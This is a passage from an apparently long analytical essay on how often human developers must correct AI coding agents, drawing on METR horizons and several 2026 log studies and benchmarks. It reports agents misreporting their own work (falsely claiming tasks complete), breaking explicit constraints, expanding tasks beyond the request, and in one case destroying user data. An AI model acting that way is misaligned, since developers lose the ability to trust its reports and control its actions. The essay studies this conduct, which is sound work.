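The simplest way to make that prediction is to assume that an agent fails at a constant rate, a model the philosopher Toby Ord proposed for AI agents in 2025. Each stretch of work then carries the same small risk of failure, and long tasks are harder only because they contain more stretches. This fits METR's early observation, in its 2025 blog post on the original paper, that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

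Here a failure means an error that would sink the task if nobody stepped in. Errors that the agent notices and repairs by itself don't count. Let λ be the number of failures per hour of task length, again in human time. The chance of getting through a task of length t without a failure is then:

p = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon H, this chance is 1/2, which gives the rate:

λ = ln 2 / H ≈ 0.69 / H

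If a person corrects each failure and the agent then continues, the expected number of failures in a task of length t is λt. An agent with a five-hour horizon fails about 0.14 times per hour, so it would fail about 5.5 times on average in a 40-hour task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail about 1.7 times in the same task.

The model also gives the chance that a task needs no more than a certain number of corrections. If corrections were the only interventions, these chances would be the agent's TCR@k. For 40-hour tasks:

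| 50% horizon | Expected corrections | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 16 hours | 1.7 | 18% | 48% | 75% |
| 40 hours | 0.7 | 50% | 85% | 97% |

Even with a time horizon of 16 hours, well below the length of the task, one available correction would raise the completion rate from 18% to 48%. If the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, that model would belong in the bottom row.

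The uncertainty in the horizon carries over to the estimated number of corrections. For Opus 4.6, the central estimate of 12 hours implies 2.3 corrections in a 40-hour task, but the ends of the confidence interval imply 5.2 and 0.4. A manager could not tell from this range whether the agent would need correcting most days or once every few weeks.

The calculation assumes that the user notices every failure immediately. If she instead noticed each one only after the agent had done another four hours' worth of work based on it, the agent would have to redo all of that work. The agent with the five-hour horizon would still need 5.5 corrections, but it would repeat about 22 hours' worth of work, more than half the length of the original task.

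The calculation also assumes that one correction fixes one failure. If each correction works only half the time, the user needs two per failure on average, and the count doubles to 11. Nobody corrects the agents in METR's runs, so its data can't show which figure is closer to the truth, or whether an agent keeps failing at the same rate after a correction. The agent might do better with the new information, or it might have to work with code that its earlier mistake has made harder to understand.

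The failure rate is also per hour that a person would take to do the work. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes the 40-hour task in eight hours, and the user has to deal with a failure about every 90 minutes.

### Does the constant rate fit METR's data?

Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons is one way to check whether an agent fails at a constant rate. Shorter tasks give the agent less time to fail, and at a constant failure rate the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, should then have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's fitted curve puts it at only a little over one hour.

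Part of this gap comes from the logistic curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. METR refitted the data for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, which brought their ratio much closer to the one a constant failure rate implies. METR also tried a Weibull survival curve, which lets the risk of failure rise, fall or stay constant as the task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard logistic did, so the shape of the curve is not strong evidence against survival models in general.

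Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem with using human time as the unit of difficulty. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the length by ten. If failures came at a constant rate over time, a 30-minute task should bring 15 times as many as a two-minute task.

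The clearest evidence comes from running the same task several times. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the rate were constant, GPT-5 would have about a 63% chance of success on a 90-minute task and a 40% chance on a three-hour task, and each run would be independent. Over six runs, at most about 7% of the tasks would then have the same result every time, but METR found that about two-thirds did.

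Many failures must therefore be specific to particular tasks. The agent may lack certain knowledge, or misread a certain kind of instruction in every run. This also helps explain why the success curve is so flat, since the average declines slowly when some tasks are easy for the agent and others are beyond its ability.

The difference affects how much help a supervisor has to give. Suppose a developer gives an agent 30 tasks, each as long as its time horizon, and about 15 fail. If the failures were random, she could rerun those 15 without giving any help, and about half would pass. After a few more rounds, hardly any would be left. But if the tasks divide as GPT-5's did, ten of the 15 will fail however often she reruns them. For those, she has to find out what the agent is missing. A one-sentence correction might be enough, or she might have to write the difficult part herself.

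The same pattern makes failures easier to anticipate. A developer who has seen an agent fail three times at a certain kind of database change has reason to expect trouble on the fourth, which she couldn't have learned from the agent's time horizon. She can watch that task closely and leave the others alone. If she relied on the constant-rate model, she would spread her attention evenly over all of them.

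### What a pass can hide

So far, a task that passed has counted as one that needed no help, but METR's programs check only what they were written to check. In follow-up work, METR had people judge the agents' output as a whole instead, and reports that performance "drops substantially" under this scoring. Its original paper had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

In the invoice example, an automatic test might click the export button and check that the file contains the right rows. An agent could pass this test even if it duplicated an existing function, formatted dates differently from every other page, and left out the documentation. The developer would then spend half an hour repairing the code before she could use it, but METR's scoring would record a success without human help.

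Counting passes that need repair as failures can greatly increase the estimated number of corrections. Suppose an agent passes half of its five-hour tasks, but half of those passes need repair before anyone would accept them. Only a quarter of the tasks then need no human work. With a constant failure rate, the horizon falls to 2.5 hours, and the expected number of corrections in a 40-hour task doubles from 5.5 to 11.

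Other evidence suggests that the gap is real but doesn't establish how large it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites a note from March that found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects, would not be merged into those projects. While testing Claude Mythos 5, METR saw it occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success to focus on. An experienced colleague might have prevented such mistakes with a short comment, but only if she was following the work.

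Newer models still have the same weakness. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

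*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap by comparing METR-style 80% horizons with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. It finds that the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the failure rate is constant, a horizon 1/33 as long means 33 times as many corrections. A manager who expected one correction over several weeks would instead see one or more every day.

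Naam's ratios are rough. He estimated METR's measurements for these models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score based on many benchmarks, rather than using the measurements themselves. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which would make the horizons measured on them look too short. But even if the true ratio were three instead of 33, the 1.7 corrections that go with a 16-hour horizon would become about five.

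### What a horizon can predict about help

The fitted success curve comes closest to predicting TCR@0. For a large batch of well-specified software tasks, similar to METR's and within the range its suite covers, the curve gives a reasonable estimate of how many will pass an automatic check without help. A team can use it to decide which tasks to hand over. If the team hands over only tasks no longer than the 80% horizon, at least four in five should pass, and far more of the very short ones.

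The curve can't show TCR@1 or TCR at any higher k, because those values depend on what happens after somebody steps in. METR would give the same horizon to two agents that each fail half of their tasks, even if one needed only a single sentence of help on each failed task and the other couldn't use any advice at all.

The measurement also excludes most other kinds of human input. METR writes its tasks so that the agent has no reason to ask what the user prefers, and nobody changes the requirements halfway through. A developer whose agent has a 40-hour horizon may still have to approve installing a library, choose between two page designs and ask for a date filter she forgot to mention. These interventions depend on how she specifies the work and configures the product, so a longer horizon need not reduce them. She may even intervene more often per task if she gives a better agent larger and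 vaguer assignments.

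## How often do people step in during real coding work, and why?

METR's agents work alone, so its data can't show how often people help them. Coding tools do log this, and in 2026 three research groups published large studies of these logs. In ordinary use, people stop an agent mid-turn about once every 10 to 20 turns. They object more often after the agent has finished, but estimates range from about 5 to 46 objections per 100 prompts. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an objection.

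### Fewer interventions, but more interruptions

Anthropic studied people, including its own staff, using its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per staff session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with a more capable agent needing less help.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Claude itself sorted the sessions into four difficulty levels and judged which succeeded. The doubling applies only to the hardest level, while the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 is an average per session. The model, the product, the tasks and the staff's skill could all have changed over those months. People may also have divided their work differently. If a developer who used to intervene 11 times over two sessions now spreads the same work and interventions over three, her average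 drops from 5.5 to 3.7, even though each task needs as much help as before.

Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent do more without asking for approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%.

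These two trends fit together because Claude Code requires permission for each action by default. Suppose the agent needs 12 tool calls to build the invoice button, and the last one would edit the wrong page. A newcomer clicks "allow" 11 times and refuses the twelfth. An experienced user has turned on automatic approval, sees the agent open the wrong file, and stops it. Both catch the same mistake, but the newcomer's log has 12 interventions and no interruptions, while the experienced user's has one intervention, an interruption.

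Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more input however they supervise the agent. Selection could also contribute, since people who find the agent useless probably stop using it well before their 750th session.

Human involvement can fall as tasks get harder. In agents that other developers had built on its models, Anthropic found a person involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none. One possible reason for the drop is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

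### Why users and agents stop the work

Anthropic also had Claude work out the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
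| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first reason for interrupting clearly includes mistakes by the agent, and it also includes cases where the agent lacked facts it may have had no way of knowing. Another 19% of interruptions came from users who had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. An interruption rate of 9% could therefore mean that the agent went wrong in 3% of turns, or somewhat more if errors also caused interruptions that fit none of the listed reasons.

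A more capable model could avoid some stops, perhaps by running the diagnostic test itself, but it would still have to ask for a password. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it can recognize to some extent when it is unsure, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

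Much of what people contribute is direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. Two people could therefore give the same agent the same task and need different numbers of messages to finish it.

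### How long the agent runs before anyone steps in

Most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but Anthropic gave more attention to the longest ones. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic compared a turn length of about 42 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

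The 42 minutes are elapsed time, while METR's five hours are human working time. An agent that finished a five-hour task in 42 minutes would match both numbers, so they are not evidence that users let the agent do only a seventh of what it can.

The two figures also cover different stretches of work. A turn ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, so one five-hour task might take ten turns of four minutes each. A 42-minute turn counts even if it produced nothing useful.

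Anthropic accepts that the numbers are not directly comparable, but argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements would all produce a steady rise. But the rise doesn't show how the agent would have done if users had left it alone for longer.

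### Most objections come after the turn

Interruptions are a small part of the corrections people make, so a supervisor who tracked only interruptions would miss most corrections. Baumann and colleagues collect sessions from developers who have installed Entire.io, a tool that saves the conversation with a coding agent alongside the code and makes it public if the project is public. The September 2026 release of their SWE-chat collection has nearly 18,000 sessions from 707 code repositories. Users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

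Work can succeed even when users push back often. In the April release, a language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 90% of sessions scored at least 50. The most common kind of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and makes precise corrections along the way. Work on visual interfaces had one of the two highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%, probably because developers often can't tell whether a page looks right until they see it.

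Some interruptions in SWE-chat come before the agent has written any code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan and try to leave planning mode, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Users apparently read the plan, disliked it, and stopped the agent before it could act. These cases are logged as interruptions, even though the users were using plan review as intended.

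These rates differ from those in the April release, which many papers still cite. Baumann and colleagues then had about 6,000 sessions, and reported pushback after 39% of turns, interruptions in 5% and clarification questions in 1.4%. Claude Code's share of sessions has since fallen from 85% to 69%, and the number of repositories has more than tripled. In the September data, all three rates are fairly stable from January to September. The rise in pushback from 39% to 46% is therefore probably due more to the change in which sessions were collected than to agents getting worse.

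### Why the studies disagree

Anthropic and Baumann et al. report roughly similar interruption rates, with 5% to 9% of turns in one study and 4.5% in the other. That makes sense, because logs record interruptions clearly and nobody has to interpret them.

In Anthropic's data, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, while in SWE-chat users interrupt more often than the agent asks. Different definitions may explain much of this. Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and infer why the agent had stopped, so its reasons include asking for a password and offering a choice of approaches. SWE-chat's example of a clarification stop is a call to a tool that shows the user a list of options. If the count relies on that tool, it misses cases where the agent ends its reply with a question such as "Should I include unpaid invoices?"

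The users also differ. Anthropic can draw on everyone who uses Claude Code interactively, whether for a company or a hobby. SWE-chat contains only sessions that people chose to publish, and about 16% of them come from Entire.io's own repository.

How often people step in may depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while the kind of work explained only 2%. If intervention habits vary in the same way, recruiting different developers could change the measured rates even if the tasks stayed the same.

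Pushback is harder to count than interruptions because each message has to be interpreted. SWE-chat uses a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to classify each message based on its text and the conversation before it. Baumann and colleagues tested the model on 100 messages that two people had labelled. On the messages they labelled independently, the two people agreed 94% of the time about whether a message was pushback. The model matched their final labels 79% of the time. A larger model reached 83%, but running it on the whole collection would have cost much more.

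An error rate of 21% makes the 45.7% estimate uncertain. If the model mislabels pushback and ordinary messages equally often, the errors largely cancel out and the true rate is about 43%. If every error were an ordinary message labeled as pushback, the true rate would be about 25%. If every error were pushback labeled as an ordinary message, it would be about 67%. The errors are unlikely to be so one-sided, but "between a third and a half" is a safer summary than 45.7%.

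The choice of definition can matter even more. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat's first release, but counted episodes of misalignment instead of messages. An episode is a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects. If she writes "still broken" four times about the same button, that can count as four pushback messages but only one episode. In sessions run from the command line, most of which came from SWE-chat, they found about five episodes per 100 user turns.

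A single project falls in between. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers built a piece of software with AI agents over about ten weeks. Of the 317 substantive human turns, 57 (18%) corrected a mistake by the agent. In three more, the human had made the mistake. About a third of all turns asked for a fix of some kind, so a looser definition of a correction could have nearly doubled the rate.

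| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Messages that correct, reject, report a failure or change the requirements | 46% of prompts |
| *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* | Messages that correct a mistake by the agent | 18% of turns |
| Tang and colleagues, code editors | Episodes of misalignment | 13 per 100 user turns |
| Tang and colleagues, command line | Episodes of misalignment | 5 per 100 user turns |
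| Anthropic | Interruptions during a turn | 5% to 9% of turns |

### What the agent did to draw an objection

Tang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They used the SWE-chat sessions and another 14,789 that developers had exported with SpecStory, mostly from agents built into code editors such as Cursor. They gave GPT-5.4 each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only given an earlier instruction. For each breakdown, the model wrote a short description and quoted the messages that showed it.

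This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them wrong. The model sometimes flagged agent behaviour that the developer had never complained about, or flagged work as skipped when it could have been done outside the log. A second pass checked every candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118, or 54%.

Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 complete sessions to check whether the method had missed anything, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage. The counts are therefore fairly reliable for conflicts that show up in the conversation.

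GPT-5.4 also labelled what happened in each episode. An episode can have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
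| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code accounts for fewer than one in five episodes. More often, the agent didn't do what the developer told it to, though it may have been able to write the code. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, but the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Another asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

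Misreporting is more troublesome for a supervisor, because she may rely on the agent's report to decide whether to check the work herself. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify that every part of a task was complete and working, and it replied that all ten items were in place. In her next message, she reported an error from a database column that didn't exist.

Surveyed developers give reasons for stepping in that are similar to those in the logs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach is wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% because it has changed more than they asked. Only about a third mentioned risky commands or files that the agent shouldn't touch. The respondents are not a representative sample, and they described their habits from memory.

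### The agent's fault or an unclear request?

Tang and colleagues also labelled the cause of each episode. Most often, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction (36.5%). In 11.1% of episodes it acted before it had looked at enough of the project, and in 9.5% it widened the scope of the task. Less often, it lost track of earlier context (4.3%) or put its default habits ahead of the developer's stated wishes (2.4%). Because some episodes have two causes, these five together cover between 58% and 64% of episodes.

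An underspecified request contributed to 15.4% of episodes, and to 44% of the episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. A clarifying question might have prevented many of those. In the remaining 26.9% of episodes, the log did not show the cause.

Where the cause was visible, the agent was therefore responsible about four times as often as the wording of the request. This ratio is approximate, because the two human annotators chose the same cause for just 65% of the episodes they both labelled, and the model matched their final answer for 72%. It can be hard to tell whether an instruction was clear, even with the whole conversation available.

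Vague requests also caused more trouble in code editors (17.7%) than on the command line (11.2%), while failures to follow a clear instruction were more common on the command line (48.5% against 30.0%). Tang and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the interface, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes fell by about 2.6 per 100 user turns every hundred days, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward passing tests more than following a developer's particular wishes, which are harder to check automatically. The logs can't show how much of the improvement came from newer models, because new users arrived and command-line agents spread during the same months.

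Episodes also cluster within repositories. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Averages can therefore mislead someone planning how much help a project will need, because two projects with the same agent may need quite different amounts of correction. A problem that nobody has fixed at its source also tends to come back.

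### Who puts the mistake right?

The conversation showed the problem being resolved in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those 1,504 resolutions, the agent fixed the mistake after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself without being told in 2.99%.

An episode counted as unresolved may still have been fixed. When a fix works, developers often move on to the next request without confirming that the problem is gone. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to report failures than to confirm successes.

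The 91.49% is partly a result of how the researchers found the episodes, because they counted a mistake only if the developer objected to it at some point. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and catches 80 of them by running its own tests before the developer has seen anything. She objects to the other 20, and the agent then fixes 18 of them while she fixes two herself. This method would count 20 episodes, with 90% resolved by the agent after pushback, even though the agent caught 80% of its mistakes on its own.

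The figure shows that when a developer has reason to complain, agents seldom fix the problem before she does. To estimate how often agents need a human to catch their errors, researchers would also have to look for mistakes in turns that nobody complained about.

Most of the visible episodes did little damage. In 90.5%, the agent wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, and in 8.4% it damaged the code or the system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In one, a developer reported that the agent's changes to a login system had destroyed existing user data. Developers may have kept these numbers low by stepping in early, so they don't measure how much damage the same agents would do unsupervised.

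### Silent edits, abandoned work and unnoticed errors

A developer who fixes a mistake by hand may never mention it to the agent. GitHub's records show who changed the code as well as who wrote comments, so researchers can estimate how often this happens. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can merge or turn down. GitHub's Copilot agent wrote each one for a task that a developer assigned. In 58% of them, nobody sent the agent any further instructions.

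A correction count would give all of those pull requests a perfect score of zero. But more than a third of them, or 22% of all pull requests, were never merged. Another 14% of the total were merged only after developers added their own changes. The project accepted the remaining 22% without any extra work by the agent or the developer. Judging the agent by corrections alone would therefore overestimate its unaided success by a factor of more than two and a half.

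The developers' own changes weren't always corrections. In one pull request, a developer added a new function and removed a redundant line that Copilot had written, so the edit was partly a new requirement and partly a correction. Sohail and colleagues examined only 20 cases closely, too few to say how the 14% splits between the two.

Pull requests in which a developer sent instructions were merged more often (78%) than those without instructions (62%). One likely reason is that people don't correct work they have already given up on. In one case, the agent edited 14 files and the developer closed the pull request without comment, then later solved the problem personally in a pull request that changed two files.

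Abandoned attempts can also hide how much help a task needed. One developer corrected Copilot nine times, gave up, and assigned it the same task again. The second attempt succeeded after another six rounds of instructions. The task took 15 interventions in total, but counting per pull request splits them into nine on a failure and six on a success.

Session logs have a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues receive a session only when the developer commits code, so if the developer discards all the code, the conversation may be missing from their collection. Other tasks never reach an agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. The tasks that would need the most corrections are therefore probably underrepresented in all these studies.

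The correction count does not include errors that nobody notices. Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said agents often claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken. Developers could report only the false claims they had caught. If an agent writes an invoice export that rounds every total down by a cent and the developer never opens the file, the log contains no corrections, just as it would if the agent had done everything right.

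## Do stronger agents need fewer corrections when the user stays the same?

The number of corrections in a session log depends on the agent's ability, the user's habits and the difficulty of the task. To isolate the agent's effect, researchers need several agents to do the same task for the same user. A real developer can't serve as the same user each time, because she learns from each attempt. Researchers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, to give different agents comparable feedback.

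With the same simulated user, the strongest agents receive clearly fewer corrections than the weakest. But correction counts don't distinguish well between agents of similar ability, and changing the user can affect the counts more than changing the agent does.

### Replaying real sessions with new agents

Sending a new agent the messages from an old session doesn't work, because those messages respond to the old agent's work. If the original developer wrote "you forgot the date column" and the new agent included it, the complaint makes no sense. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, uses a simulator that gives each piece of feedback only when the new agent's work calls for it.

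They started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions from four public collections, about half of them from SWE-chat. They kept sessions with several real user messages, a recoverable copy of the code, and a result they could check on a local machine. They dropped sessions in which the human had written most of the final change. Only 109 sessions, about 1%, became tasks. The benchmark therefore favours work with a clear goal and contains little of the vague or exploratory work that might need the most steering.

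For each task, a language model analysed what the original user wanted and what had prompted each follow-up message. The new agent receives the original opening request and works until its turn ends. The simulator then looks at a summary of the turn and the code changes. By default it stays silent, but it can instead ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to check something outside the code. For example, if the original developer complained that the invoice export listed customers, the simulator should complain only if the new agent makes a similar mistake. If she then asked for a date filter, the simulator should request one from every agent that hasn't already added it.

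A language model scores the final code against a rubric, a list of weighted goals written before any agent ran. It inspects the code, runs tests, and marks each goal as met or not. The weights sum to 1, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. The rubric describes what the program should do, so agents can pass with different designs. Even the code from the original sessions passes only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals concern the process, such as explaining the cause of a bug before editing anything.

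An automatic tagger then labels the simulator's messages, and Wu and colleagues compute:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge hints at a problem without asserting one (for example, "are you sure this covers unpaid invoices?"). A run with two corrections and three nudges scores 2.6. New requirements, neutral questions, approvals and background information add nothing to the score. This makes User Correction a better measure of agent error than a count of all interventions, as long as the tagger can distinguish corrections from new requirements.

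### The strongest and weakest agents

Seven models attempted each task twice, using the same scaffold:

| Model | Pass rate | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between pass rate and User Correction is −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. The worst model received the most corrections, about 0.8 more per task than the best model, which received the fewest.

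However, much of the correlation comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. Without MiniMax-2.7, it weakens to about −0.81. Among the four models from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.1, it reverses to about +0.84, because the two that passed more tasks also received slightly more corrections.

The reversal is only weak evidence that better agents need more help, because four points can easily line up by chance and these four scores differ by at most 0.06, or about one correction every 17 tasks. But it does mean that User Correction is of little use for choosing between similarly capable agents. GPT-5.5 passed six percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.1, yet ranking the two by correction scores alone would have put GLM-5.1 first.

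A benchmark with newer models shows much the same pattern. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, in which 12 models work on 61 tasks that unfold in stages. Automatic tests determine what the user says next. If the agent hasn't yet built the next feature, the user asks for it. If something the user already asked for fails its test, the user reports the failure, up to twice per stage.

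New requests hardly varied between models (2.23 to 2.36 per task), but corrections ranged from 1.87 to 4.03. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks (72.1%) and needed 2.00 corrections per task, while Hy3 completed the fewest (36.1%) and needed 4.03. The correlation between completion rate and corrections per task is about −0.96 across all 12 models, −0.82 without Hy3, and only about −0.3 among the seven models with the highest completion rates.

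The benchmark itself creates part of the link between completing more tasks and needing fewer corrections, because a failed test triggers a correction and the agent must pass the same tests to complete the task. Comparing models with equal completion rates is therefore more informative. Four models each completed 70.5% of the tasks, with between 1.87 and 2.07 corrections per task. Feng and colleagues argue that equal success doesn't imply equal user involvement. That is true in principle, but these four models differ by at most one correction every five tasks.

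FeatureLoop also tests an assumption behind the earlier estimates from time horizons, that one correction fixes one failure. When an agent failed a stage and then received corrections, it got everything working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. Even when it repaired the feature the user had complained about, it still left another stated requirement unmet in about a fifth of cases. An estimate that allows one correction per failure could therefore be far too low, at least for failures this hard to fix.

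### When the simulated user becomes harder to please

Researchers can find out how much the user matters by keeping the agents and tasks fixed and changing the simulated user. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, did this with 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks. The original tasks gave the agent all the requirements at once, while the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files, and reveals the other requirements along the way. The strongest agents solved about half of the original tasks but only about a quarter of the interactive versions.

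The standard simulated user is modelled on the "expert nitpicker" from SWE-chat. It writes short messages and brings up one thing at a time. Raghavendra and colleagues compared it with a neutral user that has the same goals but generally hands over more of the requirements at once. They also tried two different language models in the role of the nitpicker. Each cell gives the average number of turns per task, with the solve rate in brackets:

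| Agent | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 3.67 (29.3%) | 6.99 (25.3%) | 12.93 (24.0%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.60 (29.3%) | 6.88 (22.7%) | 11.81 (30.7%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.97 (25.3%) | 7.81 (20.0%) | 14.70 (17.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.32 (17.3%) | 6.47 (14.7%) | 9.92 (20.0%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.39 (13.3%) | 2.97 (14.7%) | 3.73 (14.7%) |

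The nitpicker nearly doubled the number of turns for four of the five agents. Those agents also solved fewer tasks, though each drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT 5.5, for example, went from 22 solved tasks to 19.

Replacing Opus 4.7 with GPT 5.5 as the nitpicker increased the number of turns again, by between 50% and 90% for the same four agents. The persona's instructions hadn't changed, but GPT 5.5 revealed the requirements in smaller pieces and inspected the agent's files far more often. The four agents differed from each other by only about one turn with the neutral user or with Opus 4.7 as the nitpicker. The leading agent also changed, as GPT 5.5 solved more tasks than Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user but fewer when GPT 5.5 played the user.

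These are counts of turns, and many of the extra turns don't reflect mistakes by the agent. In one task, the agent had to let a single network connection carry several streams of data. The neutral user gave a full specification at the start and sent two follow-up messages, the second of which approved the work. The nitpicker sent at least five follow-ups. In several of them, the nitpicker called part of the agent's design wrong and then specified the desired names and fields, apparently for the first time. A tagger that looks for claims that the work is wrong could easily count these messages as corrections, but the agent could not have known those details beforehand.

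Kimi K2.6 had the fewest turns and the lowest solve rates. In most runs, it submitted its work after the first piece of feedback, before the user could reveal the remaining requirements.

More turns can also mean that the agent is asking good questions. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) hid most of the details of 500 software problems and let agents ask a simulated user for them. With a standard scaffold, GPT-5-mini averaged 2.1 turns and solved 34.3% of the problems. With a scaffold that prompted it to list and fill in missing information, it averaged 8.4 turns and solved 58.8%. Each model tested solved the most problems with the scaffold in which it sought information most often. The larger GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini with the new scaffold, and some of its failures came from asking unnecessary questions.

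### What the user knows and how she steers

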